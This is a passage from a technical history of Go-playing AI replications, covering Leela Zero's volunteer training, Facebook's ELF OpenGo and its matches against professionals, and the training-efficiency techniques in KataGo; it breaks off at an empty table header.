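Several early problems were programming errors. The version of 21 November 2017 fixed a bug that had weakened the program's endgame. According to Leela Zero's *Releases*, a version published on 7 December raised the default search to 1,600 playouts and let the program resign some of its games, and another version seven hours later fixed a search bug that mainly hurt White. Such a bug does more damage in training than in an ordinary match, because if White loses games it should have won, the network learns to underrate White's positions.

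One bug made progress very slow for the first 800,000 games, according to a post in the thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018). Wu later estimated that it affected the first 10% to 15% of the run. Bugs were hard to recognise from the outside. When players asked in early January 2018 why the program had stopped improving, the cause could have been an error, a network that had reached its limit or bad luck with candidate networks. A new network about 200 Elo points stronger arrived within days. Later that month the project moved to the network with 6 blocks and 128 channels, and another post in the thread reported great improvements after a further fix.

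Some behaviour looked like a bug but was not. Volunteers noticed self-play games that ended after two moves. Randomness in the search had led Black to pass, and White had then passed too and won on komi. The early programs also left dead stones on the board. Leela Zero's scoring rules count every stone that the opponent has not actually captured, so the network had to learn on its own to capture them.

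Pascutto also corrected a small flaw in DeepMind's design. AlphaGo Zero's network received the colour to move as a board-sized grid filled with ones for Black and zeros for White. The network also filled the space beyond the edge of the board with zeros, so the edge was easier to detect when Black was to move than when White was. Leela Zero used two grids, one for each colour, so that its network could detect the edge equally well for both.

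### Games against professionals

By the beginning of January 2018, Leela Zero was ranked 4 dan on the Fox Go server after more than 200 games against people, while still using a small network of 5 blocks and 64 channels. In early April it beat professionals, including national champions, on Yike, a Chinese Go platform. Yike's chief executive, Fu Qixuan, told Xinhua that Leela Zero was "beginning to feel like AlphaGo".

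The program also made some very amateurish mistakes in those games. Pascutto thought gaps in its knowledge were more visible because nobody had programmed in human knowledge to cover them. The best-known gap was the ladder, a sequence in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps escaping by one move, often all the way across the board. A beginner can follow a ladder because every move is forced, but a network has to recognise how it will end from stones far away, or the search has to read dozens of moves ahead. In the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online Go Server forum, a player noted that the program still sometimes lost games because of ladders, even with 40 blocks.

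In May 2018 Pascutto said that Leela Zero had surpassed human players. The games on Yike support this only in part, because Xinhua did not report an overall score, the time limits or the hardware. Eight months later, a player in *How strong is Leela Zero* (2019) guessed that on an ordinary graphics card, in fairly fast games, it was about as strong as a professional but not a top one. Both could be right if Pascutto was thinking of better hardware or longer searches. Pascutto made a more modest claim in an undated talk abstract, *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, writing that anyone with a personal computer could potentially have a professional-level sparring partner.

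### The games from Facebook's networks

Facebook (2018) released the code and weights of ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018. Its network beat Leela Zero's 980–18 in a match that Tian and colleagues later published. The two networks had nearly the same structure, and two days after the release Pascutto announced in *Message by Facebook AI group*, a thread begun by Althöfer (2018), that the project had converted Facebook's network to Leela Zero's format. The first attempt at conversion had apparently gone wrong. A post in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* described a test match on the volunteers' machines that the project called off because the converted network was losing badly.

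After the conversion, AutoGTP could generate self-play games with Facebook's network as easily as with Leela Zero's own, and the project added such games to its training data. Leela Zero then learned from the searches of a much stronger player as well as from its own, so it could copy in weeks what it would otherwise have had to discover. Wu thought this probably sped up Leela Zero's learning.

Leela Zero is therefore an independent replication of AlphaGo Zero only up to early May 2018. Its results before then, including the wins on Yike and the games at the Fuzhou tournament, came only from Pascutto's code and the volunteers' computers. The later networks are stronger partly because they were also trained on games from Facebook's run on 2,000 GPUs. How much those games helped is hard to say, since nobody trained a second Leela Zero without them. Pascutto's statement that the program had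 surpassed humans dates from the month of Facebook's release, so it is weak evidence of what the volunteers had achieved on their own.

The borrowed games also make it harder to estimate how much computation Leela Zero required. Wu estimated the computation the project had used for self-play and called the figure highly approximate. The figure is too low because it leaves out the games that volunteers generated with Facebook's networks. It also leaves out the computation used to train those networks.

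Facebook later released a second, stronger network. At equal thinking time, it won 18 of 20 games against Leela Zero's 160th network, a lead of about 380 Elo points, though 20 games are too few for a precise figure. Leela Zero then moved to 20-block networks. The project also had a 40-block network, trained on both Facebook's games and its own, that was about as strong as Facebook's second network. The 40-block network took twice as long per position, so at first the project mainly used it to generate better games for training the 20-block networks.

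Leela Zero eventually caught up with Facebook's ELF OpenGo. In a match posted in *LZ's progression*, its 213th network lost to Facebook's second network by 19 games to 18. Facebook's network had 3,201 visits per move and Leela Zero's had 1,601, which made their thinking times about equal. Wu found that Leela Zero's last several networks were much stronger than Facebook's final one, but his tests gave both sides the same number of visits, which favours the larger and slower network. According to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post about KataGo, Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level.

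The project's own ratings are little help in comparing Leela Zero with AlphaGo, because they came from matches between successive networks, which inflates them. By the time the volunteers had played 11.4 million self-play games, Leela Zero's rating had reached 13,400, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. One player compared the number of games with DeepMind's and guessed that Leela Zero was near AlphaGo Master in strength, but another pointed out that the Facebook games might have affected its progress.

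### The end of the run

The last version listed in Leela Zero's *Releases* is 0.17, dated 4 April 2019, but training continued. In December 2019 Pascutto told the volunteers that they had played 500,000 games without producing a better network (quoted in Sigaty, 2019, *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020*). All the games in the training set now came from one network, so the set offered little new to learn from. Pascutto enlarged it to 750,000 games and lowered the learning rate one last time. He wrote that if this failed, the first training run would end after slightly more than two years.

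One forum member replied that every network size has a limit and that the project should move to a larger one, as it had done before. Pascutto had decided not to start a second run himself. He wrote that the project had achieved much more than he had set out to do but had taken a lot of his time, especially in the first year. He suggested that volunteers join SAI, a program developed from Leela Zero, or KataGo, which he had heard was considering a volunteer run. Wu estimated that KataGo was already learning at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

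Pascutto planned to switch the server off on 31 January 2020. Three new networks passed the test within a week of his message, and the server stayed up until 15 February 2021. The computers were still available at the end, but the project mainly lacked someone with the time to run it.

### Leela Chess Zero

In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a developer of the chess program Stockfish, announced Leela Chess Zero. In *Announcing lczero*, posted under the username gladius, he described it as a port of Leela Zero's code to chess. As with Leela Zero, volunteers generated the games and a central process trained the networks.

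Leela Chess Zero, the chess version of the project, needed many more games. After a period of development and test runs, it trained its first high-quality series of networks on about 52 million games, from roughly number 15 million to number 67 million, according to LCZero's *lc0 training* (2018). The series had nearly stopped improving by late August 2018. When DeepMind disclosed more of AlphaZero's settings that December, the chess project adopted them, and its networks became stronger and trained more efficiently. In May 2019 Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading contest between chess programs.

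## ELF OpenGo: a large laboratory repeats the experiment

Facebook AI Research had the hardware that Leela Zero lacked. In early 2018, a team of seven there set out to rebuild AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero and publish the result. Tian's slides about the project, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, summarize what DeepMind had left other researchers as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". By April, the team's program, ELF OpenGo, was beating top professionals.

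Before ELF OpenGo, team member Yuandong Tian had co-written DarkForest, a Facebook Go program that learned from human games. Tian and Zhu described it in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). ELF OpenGo reused DarkForest's code for the rules of Go. It ran on ELF, Facebook's existing platform for training programs on games, which the team extended to coordinate up to 2,000 machines.

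### Making GPUs stand in for TPUs

Facebook used 2,000 NVIDIA V100 data-centre GPUs for self-play and eight more, in a single machine, for training. DeepMind's TPUs evaluated this kind of network much faster than GPUs, so Facebook's team had to use each GPU more efficiently.

A GPU is most efficient when it evaluates many positions together. Tian and colleagues found that throughput rose almost in proportion to batch size up to 16 positions, and kept rising noticeably up to 128. A single search cannot easily fill a batch that large, because each playout depends on the results of earlier ones. The team therefore ran 32 self-play workers on every GPU, each with eight threads, so up to 256 positions could be waiting for evaluation at once. It capped batches at 128 positions and used lower-precision arithmetic. Each GPU then produced about one move per second at 1,600 playouts per move, compared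 with 2.5 moves per second for DeepMind with a network of the same size.

However, each game became slow. When 32 games share a GPU that makes one move per second, each game advances one move about every half minute, and a game of 150 moves takes 80 minutes. Meanwhile, the training machine finished a new network every 10 to 15 minutes.

This was a poor fit for the AlphaGo Zero recipe, which the team tried first. In that version, about 100 GPUs only played test games between networks. Whenever a new network passed the test, all the self-play machines discarded their unfinished games and started again, which wasted a lot of work because games lasted an hour or more.

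The team then switched to AlphaZero's arrangement, which had no test games and no restarts. Each machine loaded the latest network and continued the game in progress. This raised self-play output more than fivefold on Facebook's hardware, but it meant that several networks might play parts of the same game. Tian and colleagues checked and found the effect mild, which they had expected because the training set already mixed games from more than 25 networks.

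More training machines would not have helped, because they would have reduced the number of self-play games per training step. The run produced about 13 games per step, and the team found that training suffered when the ratio fell well below 10, probably because the network began memorising the games. Each step used 2,048 positions, about as many as 13 games contain, so the network trained on each position roughly once. AlphaGo Zero trained successfully with a ratio of 7, so the limit of 10 may be particular to Facebook's system.

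### Settings and accidents

DeepMind's papers left out some settings, so Facebook had to find them by trial. For the search constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, the team ran shortened training runs with three different values, and 1.5 was clearly the best. For virtual loss, which keeps parallel playouts from all following the same path, the team played the same network against itself with different values. A value of 0.5 won 49% of games against the default of 1.0, but 0.1 won only 22% and 2.0 only 32%. A group that guessed wrong could therefore have lost 100 Elo points or more in playing strength, even if its code had no errors.

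Other problems showed up only in training. Early in the main run, the network overestimated White's chances, so the program resigned too soon as Black. White then won more of the recorded games, and the next network learned from those games that White was usually winning. The system broke this loop by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins.

Another problem came from batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network using running averages of their size. The averages lagged behind the changing weights, which made the network play worse. The team fixed this by recomputing the averages from fresh data after every 1,000 steps, and added the option to PyTorch, Facebook's machine-learning library.

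In one accidental experiment, the team divided the policy part of the loss function by 362, the number of possible moves including a pass, so the network learned almost entirely to predict winners. The program still reached amateur dan level before its progress nearly stopped. Tian concluded that the method is quite stable, since it still works to some extent when parts of it are wrong. This stability also makes bugs harder to find, because a program with a serious error can keep improving for a long time.

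### The prototype and the final network

Facebook's best-known results come from two different networks, and it is easy to credit one with the other's achievements.

| | Prototype | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 blocks, 224 channels | 20 blocks, 256 channels |
| Training | about two weeks, 2,000 GPUs | 16 days, 2,000 GPUs |
| Method | mixture of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | AlphaZero |
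| Can others repeat the training? | no | yes, with enough hardware |
| Main evidence of strength | 20–0 against professionals | about 150 Elo above the prototype |
| Weights released | May 2018 | February 2019 |

The two-week figure for the prototype comes from Meta, formerly Facebook. The team changed the code while the prototype was training, so even Facebook could not repeat the training. One aim of the later run was to reproduce Facebook's own progress. Tian advised others who train such systems to fix the random seeds and record the exact version of the code behind every result.

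The main run started from random weights and took 1.5 million training steps, with the learning rate cut to a tenth after each 500,000. It produced about 20 million self-play games. Tian and colleagues judged the network superhuman after nine days, based on a comparison with the prototype, not on new games against professionals. The new network matched the prototype after roughly a million steps, so if the prototype was superhuman, the new network was too.

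By the end of the run, the network was winning 60% of its games against the prototype, a lead of only 70 Elo points. The 150-point lead was for the network Facebook chose as final, which it saved after 1.29 million steps, and means winning about 70% of games. The leads can differ this much because the network's strength rose and fell throughout the run, even against much weaker opponents and even at the lowest learning rate. Ratings from matches between successive networks did not show some of these setbacks. They kept rising between steps 300,000 and 400,000, when a comparison among all the saved networks showed a decline.

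Based on the win rates, Tian and colleagues thought they could have halved the training to 250,000 steps at each learning rate and reached similar strength. When they continued to 2 million steps at a still lower learning rate, the network barely improved and training became unstable. They suggested that successive networks had become nearly identical, so their games offered little variety to learn from. Pascutto gave much the same explanation when Leela Zero stalled in 2019.

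### Twenty games against professionals

Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, announced that the program had won all 14 of its games against four South Korean professionals ranked in the world's top 30. By early June its record against them was 20–0, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Facebook AI “OpenGo” to play simuls at 2018 U.S. Go Congress* (2018). Kim Ji-seok (then ranked third in the world), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th) each lost five games.

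The conditions favoured the professionals more than in most earlier matches against programs. ELF OpenGo ran on one GPU and took about 50 seconds per move, enough for some 80,000 playouts, and did not search during its opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit. A typical game lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them substantial bonuses for winning.

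A clean sweep cannot show that a program always wins. Suppose ELF OpenGo's true chance of winning each game was $p$, the same in every game and independent of the other results. It would then win all 20 with probability $p^{20}$, and this falls below one in twenty when

$$p < 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

The results are therefore strong evidence that the program would win at least 86% of games against this group, a lead of about 317 Elo points. The evidence about any one player is much weaker, because five straight wins rule out only a win rate below 55% by the same standard.

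This result suggests that the program was superhuman, even though the players ranked first and second in the world did not take part. Tian's slides list the four players' ratings, which average 3,527. Kim, ranked third in the world, was rated 3,590. If these ratings behave like Elo ratings, a program at least 317 points above the average would be about 250 points above Kim and would beat him in about four games out of five. A stronger human could come closer to the program's level but would be very unlikely to match it.

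Tian and colleagues credit all 20 wins to the prototype. But according to the release notes for the game records, posted under the PyTorch name, a weaker, earlier network played the first two games, searching only 20,000 playouts per move. If those two games are among the 20, the prototype won 18, and the bound drops from 86% to 85%. The archive has 12 of the first 14 games, because the players asked Facebook not to publish the other two, and it does not list who played each game.

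Tian also reported a 27–0 record against Taiwanese professionals with 2,000 playouts per move, a fortieth of the search used against the Koreans. The slides do not give the players' names or time limits, so the result is weak evidence of how ELF OpenGo would fare against the best players. It does suggest that the program did not need 50 seconds per move to beat a typical professional.

### The match with Leela Zero

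Facebook first reported beating Leela Zero 200–0. Leela Zero's developers questioned the setup, and the Facebook team found that it had given their program less time than intended. It reran the match with 50 seconds per move for both sides and got 198–2. In the longer match that Facebook published, ELF OpenGo won 980 games and lost 18, with two more abandoned when Leela Zero hung. Converted to Elo, the score gives a gap of

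$$400 \log_{10}\frac{980}{18} \approx 694$$

or roughly 700 points. With so few losses, chance alone could move the result by about 100 points either way.

Both programs ran on a V100, and Leela Zero used its network of 25 April 2018, with 15 blocks and 192 channels. By the rule used earlier to estimate computation for Leela Zero's networks, the prototype needed about 1.8 times as much computation per position, so it did not win by using a less demanding network to search more deeply. Facebook's larger network, trained on far more hardware, was much stronger for the same thinking time.

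The volunteers had made up much of this difference by the time Facebook released its final network in February 2019, helped by games from Facebook's earlier networks. In a test on the volunteers' machines, Leela Zero's 204th network beat Facebook's final network 60–34, excluding two apparently misconfigured games. Uberdude pointed out in *Elf OpenGo paper released* that this test gave both sides equal visits, which favoured Leela Zero's slower 40-block network. The score is therefore compatible with Tian and colleagues' claim that ELF OpenGo was still the strongest open-source program on equal hardware.

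### What the experiments found

DeepMind's papers do not allow a fair comparison between AlphaGo Zero's training method and AlphaZero's, so Facebook ran its own. It trained two small networks, of 5 blocks and 64 channels, for 12 hours each on equivalent hardware. The network trained with AlphaZero's method beat the other 100–0.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fact that AlphaZero's machines never had to wait for one another. The result compares speed early in training, and is weak evidence about which method produces the stronger program in the end. It also depends on the hardware. Facebook lost a lot of time waiting because its games were slow, and a laboratory with faster processors would have lost less. In DeepMind's match between the trained programs, the score was only 60–40.

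Another experiment measured how much the program gained from searching longer. The team played the final network against itself, giving one side twice as many playouts, at settings from 800 to 25,600. White won 80% to 90% of games with the doubled search, but Black won only 55% to 75%, and the benefit to Black almost disappeared at the higher settings. Komi explains at least part of the difference. If a komi of 7.5 points slightly favours White at this level, White wins more than half the games even when both sides search equally. Averaging the two colours removes that effect. Tian's typical figures of 85% for White and 65% for Black average to 75%, a gain of about 190 Elo points, close to the paper's overall estimate of 200.

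The prototype that played the professionals used 80,000 playouts, 50 times the 1,600 used in self-play, or between five and six doublings. Even if each doubling added much less than 200 points at that depth, the prototype was probably hundreds of points stronger than the same network at its training settings. Tian concluded that the size of the network limited ELF OpenGo's strength more than the amount of training did. If a network could learn everything its search found, searching longer would add little.

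The team also studied how the program learned. They had expected it to learn endgames first, because those moves are closest to the result, and openings last. Openings did lag behind, but the middle game and the late moves improved at almost the same rate, and Tian and colleagues could not fully explain why. The program's agreement with professional players' moves stopped rising at about 46% after 125,000 steps, less than a tenth of the way through training, but the network kept getting stronger.

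### Ladders

ELF OpenGo beat some of the best players in the world without mastering ladders, the forced chases that also troubled Leela Zero. Facebook collected 100 ladder positions from games the prototype had played on a public server for Go programs, and tested the networks on them throughout the main run. Performance improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse each time the team lowered it, and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts reduced but did not eliminate them.

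Facebook (2019) argued that ladders are difficult because they can run for 30 moves or more, usually with only one correct move at each step. If the search picks the right move 95% of the time, it follows a 30-move ladder to the end with a probability of $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. Tian and colleagues suspected that the network memorises particular cases instead of learning the repeating pattern, because its layers combine information from neighbouring points, which suits local shapes but not a diagonal chase across the board. According to Tian's slides, the program learns gradually. It runs a ladder and loses, later runs a shorter one and loses, and eventually stops starting them.

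The weakness affected real games. In one of the published games against the professionals, ELF OpenGo ran out a ladder that did not work and lost two stones, according to a post in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. Its own estimate showed it falling behind, but the professional could not hold the lead. At least one of Leela Zero's 18 wins also came from a misread ladder. The same post relayed that Facebook's developers knew about the problem and had chosen not to add a special fix, to keep to a method without human knowledge. Tian said the program was so strong anyway because it usually found other moves and avoided these positions.

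Its opponents were not looking for such weaknesses systematically. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research organisation FAR AI later trained a program to exploit flaws in Go programs. That program won 3.5% of its games against the final network at 80,000 playouts per move.

### What Facebook released

In May 2018 Facebook released the code and the prototype's weights under a licence that let anyone reuse them. It later added a version of the prototype trained for about 250,000 more steps. In February 2019 it released the final network, all 20 million self-play games, 1,500 intermediate networks from the run, and a version for Windows.

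Without the games, the code would have been of limited use. Facebook acknowledged that most researchers lacked the computing resources to repeat the training, and self-play was the most computationally demanding part. Anyone who downloaded the games could train a network on them without repeating that computation, and researchers could use the intermediate networks to study how the program's play had developed.

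Go players quickly adopted ELF OpenGo. The organisers of the 2018 U.S. Go Congress scheduled 60 teaching games against it, with an annotated record for each participant. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, South Korea's professional Go body, said that almost every competitive professional in the country had been using the program to analyse games. Facebook reported this in its announcement, but the claim is plausible, since professionals could run a program on their own computers that had beaten four of their strongest colleagues. Researchers could also study the network without training one themselves. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) analyses it alongside an amateur-level program trained on 228,000 games.

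Facebook used the program to review 87,000 professional games played between 1700 and 2018. Professionals' agreement with its moves rose over the centuries and jumped in 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match. Facebook took this as a sign that strong programs had improved human play, but conceded that the correlation was not conclusive. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of skill, because players can copy a program's moves without understanding them.

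## How KataGo learned from less computation

David Wu started KataGo as a personal research project. Wu's employer, the trading firm Jane Street, helped with the training runs, according to its February 2019 announcement of the first results. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and learned only from its own games, but Wu changed many of the steps so that the network learned more from each game. By the middle of 2019, KataGo had surpassed Facebook's final network after training for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computation Facebook had used.

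Several of the changes address how little each self-play game teaches the network about estimating who will win. In the AlphaGo Zero recipe, a 200-move game provides 200 targets for the network's move probabilities, one from each search. For its value estimates, the game provides only the final result, which is applied to all 200 positions. That result is also noisy. If Black was winning at move 50 but lost after a blunder at move 150, the position at move 50 goes into the training data as a loss for Black. Such errors average out only over a great many games.

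Wu measured the contribution of six techniques with ablations, which are training runs that leave out one component and keep everything else the same. Each ran for about two days. Wu then rated networks from all the runs using a pool of about 147,000 games and estimated how much more computation training took without each component. For example, the run without global pooling (a way for the network to use information from the whole board) reached a rating of 1,153 after the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by a 20-block network. The full program reached that rating after about 1.56 billion, so training without pooling took 1.60 times as much computation.

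### Fast and full searches

The best number of playouts per move differs for the policy and value targets. Short searches give the network more game results to learn from for the same computation. The games are of lower quality, but this matters little for learning who is winning. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's value network on games in which the policy network chose moves without search.

Learning move probabilities requires longer searches. After a short search, the visit counts are still close to the network's initial probabilities, so the network can learn little from them. Informal tests by a Leela Zero contributor suggested that the ideal number of visits per move for this purpose was not far from AlphaZero's 800.

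KataGo varies the length of the search at random, which Wu calls playout cap randomization. At the start of the main run, a random quarter of moves got a full search of 600 playouts and the rest got a fast search of 100. Only positions with a full search went into the training data. The fast searches just moved the game along, and KataGo turned off the exploration noise in them so that it played as well as it could. The average cost per move was

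$$0.25 \times 600 + 0.75 \times 100 = 225 \text{ playouts}$$

With a fixed 600 playouts, a 200-move game costs 120,000. The same budget could be spent in these ways:

| Search | Average playouts per move | Games finished | Positions for training | Playouts behind each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 600 | 600 | 1 | 200 | 600 |
| Fixed at 225 | 225 | 2.7 | 533 | 225 |
| A quarter at 600, the rest at 100 | 225 | 2.7 | 133 | 600 |

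For the same computation, randomization produces 2.7 times as many game results as a fixed 600 playouts per move, and two-thirds as many move targets. Compared with a fixed 225 playouts, it produces the same number of game results and a quarter as many move targets, but each target comes from a much deeper search.

Wu tested fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts, and randomization clearly beat them all. Because the runs at 200 and 250 used about as much computation per move as the randomized version, they suggest that the gain did not come simply from searching less. At a fixed 600, the network began memorizing its few games, even though Wu doubled the number of recent positions it trained on. The factor for this technique was 1.37, but Wu does not say which fixed limit that is relative to. After two days, the main run moved to limits of 1,000 and 200 playouts, an average of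 400 per move.

Evidence from other games is mixed. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, added the technique to their own variant of AlphaZero for Connect Four, and the program learned more from a fixed amount of training. They averaged 30 runs per version, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but Connect Four is far smaller than Go.

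*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tried a similar scheme in chess and dropped it. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer early on, so extra games are worth less. With fast searches of 150 playouts, 43% of the search work went into moves that were not recorded as main training positions, compared with a third in KataGo's first setting. The scheme also used GPUs inefficiently, because once the fast searches finished, too few full searches were left to fill a batch. Braun's case rests mainly on these inefficiencies rather than on a measured loss of strength.

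The best fixed number of playouts also varies a lot between set-ups. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 4, 16, 64 and 256 playouts for AlphaZero on the full Go board and found that 16 gave the most efficient learning, far fewer than any number Wu tried. A likely reason is that the best number rises as training goes on and the network's initial move predictions improve.

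### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Wu noticed in informal tests that AlphaGo Zero's exploration noise could fail even when it landed on a good move. The search tried the move once, the first evaluation was poor, and the search never came back to it. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has had at least one playout a guaranteed minimum:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(c) = \left( k \, P(c) \sum_{c'} N(c') \right)^{1/2}$$

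Here $P(c)$ is the probability of move $c$ after the noise, the sum is the number of playouts so far at the root, and $k$ is 2. Because of the square root, quadrupling the playouts only doubles the minimum, so a bad move takes up a smaller share of a longer search.

Suppose the noise raises a move's probability to 2.5%, and its first evaluation is 0.5 below the best move's on the scale from −1 to +1. After 600 playouts, the ordinary search formula with KataGo's constant of 1.1 gives the move a bonus of about 0.34, which is too small to make up the difference, so the move stays at one playout. The forced minimum is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.025 \times 600} \approx 5.5$, so KataGo gives it six. If one of these finds a strong continuation, the move's average rises and the ordinary formula starts to select it.

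But most of these moves are bad. AlphaZero trains its network on the raw visit counts, so the network learns to give some probability to bad moves that the search tried only because of noise. More forced playouts would make this worse. KataGo avoids the problem by pruning the training target. After the search, it subtracts a move's forced playouts as long as the search formula would still not rank that move above the most visited one, then removes any move left with a single playout. In the example, the bad move disappears from the target. A move that turned out well keeps its playouts, because the formula would have selected it anyway.

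Pruning lets the program explore widely without training the network to play the exploratory moves. It also makes very small probabilities meaningful. KataGo's later notes describe a position in which the network gave the correct move a probability of only 0.008%, which was still higher than it gave almost any arbitrary move. Without pruning, the network would have learned to give some probability to noise moves, which might have hidden that difference.

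Removing both forced playouts and pruning gave the smallest of the six factors, 1.25. Trudeau and Bowling found that the two techniques also helped in Connect Four, and Braun kept both for chess.

### Global pooling

A Go network consists mostly of convolutions, layers that combine each point with its immediate neighbours, so information moves only one point per layer. KataGo's smallest network had a wider first layer that reached two points, followed by 12 ordinary ones, for a total reach of 14 points. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. Deeper networks can reach across in principle, but they have to learn to pass the information along at every layer.

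Some decisions in Go depend on the whole board. In a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid recapturing immediately. A player who wants to recapture must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The right move in one corner can therefore depend on how many threats are available in the other three corners.

Global pooling gives the network a summary of the whole board. In KataGo's 20-block network, three of the blocks take 64 of their 256 channels and compute three numbers for each channel: its average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and its maximum. The network uses the resulting 192 numbers to raise or lower the other 192 channels at every point. This allows a signal that a ko is under way to affect moves anywhere on the board in a single step.

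Wu had developed this technique in GoNN, earlier experiments that trained networks to predict moves in human games. In one experiment with 16 pooled channels, one channel learned to detect ko fights. Others tracked the phase of the game or the areas each player controlled. After a ko capture, the network suggested distant threats that it would never have suggested otherwise.

Wu later tested how pooling affected playing strength, using networks trained on games from Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Pooling added about 78 Elo points at 400 playouts per move and 63 at 100, with almost no loss of speed. Two identically trained networks without pooling differed by only 2 and 19 points, so the gain was probably real.

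In KataGo's ablations, the factor for pooling was 1.60. Its benefit was small early in the run and larger later, even though the early networks had the shortest reach, so reach is probably not the whole explanation. A weak network may be too poor at ko fights to use the pooled information.

### Predicting the reply, the owners and the score

Besides the best move and the winner, KataGo's network learns to predict other things that follow from a position. This gives it more to learn from each game with almost no extra computation, because self-play already produces the answers.

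One of these predictions is the opponent's reply. The network outputs a second set of move probabilities, for the following turn, and training compares them with the search results from that turn. This prediction has a weight of 0.15 in the loss function, compared with 1 for the ordinary move prediction. KataGo never uses the predicted reply in play. It serves only to improve the network's internal description of the position, and training without it took about 1.30 times as much computation to reach the same strength.

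The idea came from Facebook's earlier program DarkForest. Tian and Zhu designed its network to predict several moves ahead instead of only the next one, as they described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. As far as Wu knew, nobody had used this in AlphaZero-style self-play before KataGo.

The largest factor, 1.65, came from predicting who would own each point at the end of the game and by how much the winner would win. The result of a game depends entirely on these details. If Black loses because a group in one corner dies, the result alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. The final ownership does show this, because the errors are concentrated in that corner. The ownership term in the loss function is

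$$-w_o \sum_{i} \Big[ y_i \log q_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - q_i) \Big]$$

where the sum runs over every point $i$ on the board. The label $y_i$ is 1 if Black ends up owning the point, 0 if White does, and 0.5 if they share it, and $q_i$ is the network's estimate of the chance that Black will own it. The weight $w_o$ is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board, or about 0.0042 on a full board.

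Suppose the network gives Black a 90% chance of owning each of 40 points in a corner, and White ends up with all of them. Each point adds $0.0042 \times 2.30$, or about 0.0096, to the loss, for a total of about 0.38. If Black had kept the corner, the 40 points together would have added less than 0.02. Nearly all of the correction therefore applies to the network's predictions for that corner. A full board provides 361 ownership labels per position, compared with one label for the win or loss.

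KataGo assigns a probability to every possible final score margin, and two more loss terms train this prediction. One depends only on the probability the network gave to the actual margin. The other grows with the distance between the prediction and the actual margin. If the network were certain of a margin that turned out to be off by $d$ points, this second penalty would be $0.02d$.

Wu found that extra predictions of this kind still improved efficiency at the end of the ablation runs, when the networks had reached about professional strength, even though a network that strong can already predict roughly who owns what. Wu suggested more generally that when a result is the sum of smaller events, or depends closely on them, training the network to predict those events is likely to help.

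This idea also had a precedent in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017), by a Taiwanese team that did not include David Wu. Their network predicted the ownership of every point and the chance of winning at 41 different values of komi. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins at every komi below seven and loses at every komi above it, so one game provides many labels. Their program won 67.6% of its games against a version with an ordinary value network, a lead of about 128 Elo points. It first learned moves from human games, whereas KataGo applied the same idea to training that started from random play.

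KataGo uses its score predictions in play as well. Besides the value of winning or losing, which is +1 or −1, its search adds a smaller value for the final margin $x$:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c_{\text{score}} \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left( \frac{x - x_0}{b} \right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c_{\text{score}}$ began at 0.5. On a 19×19 board, finishing ten points better than predicted is worth about 0.15, as much as raising the chance of winning by eight percentage points. The curve flattens further from $x_0$, so gambling on a huge margin gains little. Wu included this mainly for handicap games and for analysing human games. The February announcement said it also sped up learning, but it is not one of the six components in the ablation table.

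### Knowledge of Go in the inputs

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, KataGo's receives facts about the position that ordinary code can calculate from the rules. These include which groups have one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points) and which areas are safe even if their owner passes on every turn. Another input indicates which margins are possible for the given komi and board size.

The inputs also mark stones that a player can capture in a ladder and moves that would start one. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both had trouble with these long forced chases. In GoNN, Wu had trained a network only to find ladders, and it did well, especially with extra layers that carried information along diagonals. But adding those layers to a network trained on human moves did not teach it ladders, and training one network to predict both moves and ladders mostly failed to teach it the long ones. Supplying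 the answer as an input worked better than either. The network still sometimes ran from a ladder it could not escape, probably because professionals rarely play out such mistakes and the training games contained few examples. Wu expected self-play to fix this, since a program that starts by playing random moves makes the mistake and loses the stones.

Two small shortcuts also save time at the end of a game. After several passes in a row, KataGo does not allow moves inside territory that is already safe. It also slightly favours passing when another move would leave the score unchanged.

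Removing the extra inputs and the shortcuts together gave a factor of 1.55. This roughly indicates what Facebook's team gave up by having no special fix for ladders, although the ablation does not separate ladders from the other inputs. KataGo still had to learn all its strategy, because none of the inputs indicate which moves are good.

### The 19-day run

Like Leela Zero, KataGo began with a small network and moved to larger ones. While one network played, a separate GPU trained the next larger network on the same games, and the larger network replaced the smaller one once its average loss was as low. The last column of the table estimates computation using the same rule as the earlier comparison of Leela Zero's networks.

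| Blocks × channels | In use until day | Total games by then | Wu's estimate of strength | Cost per position, relative to the final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
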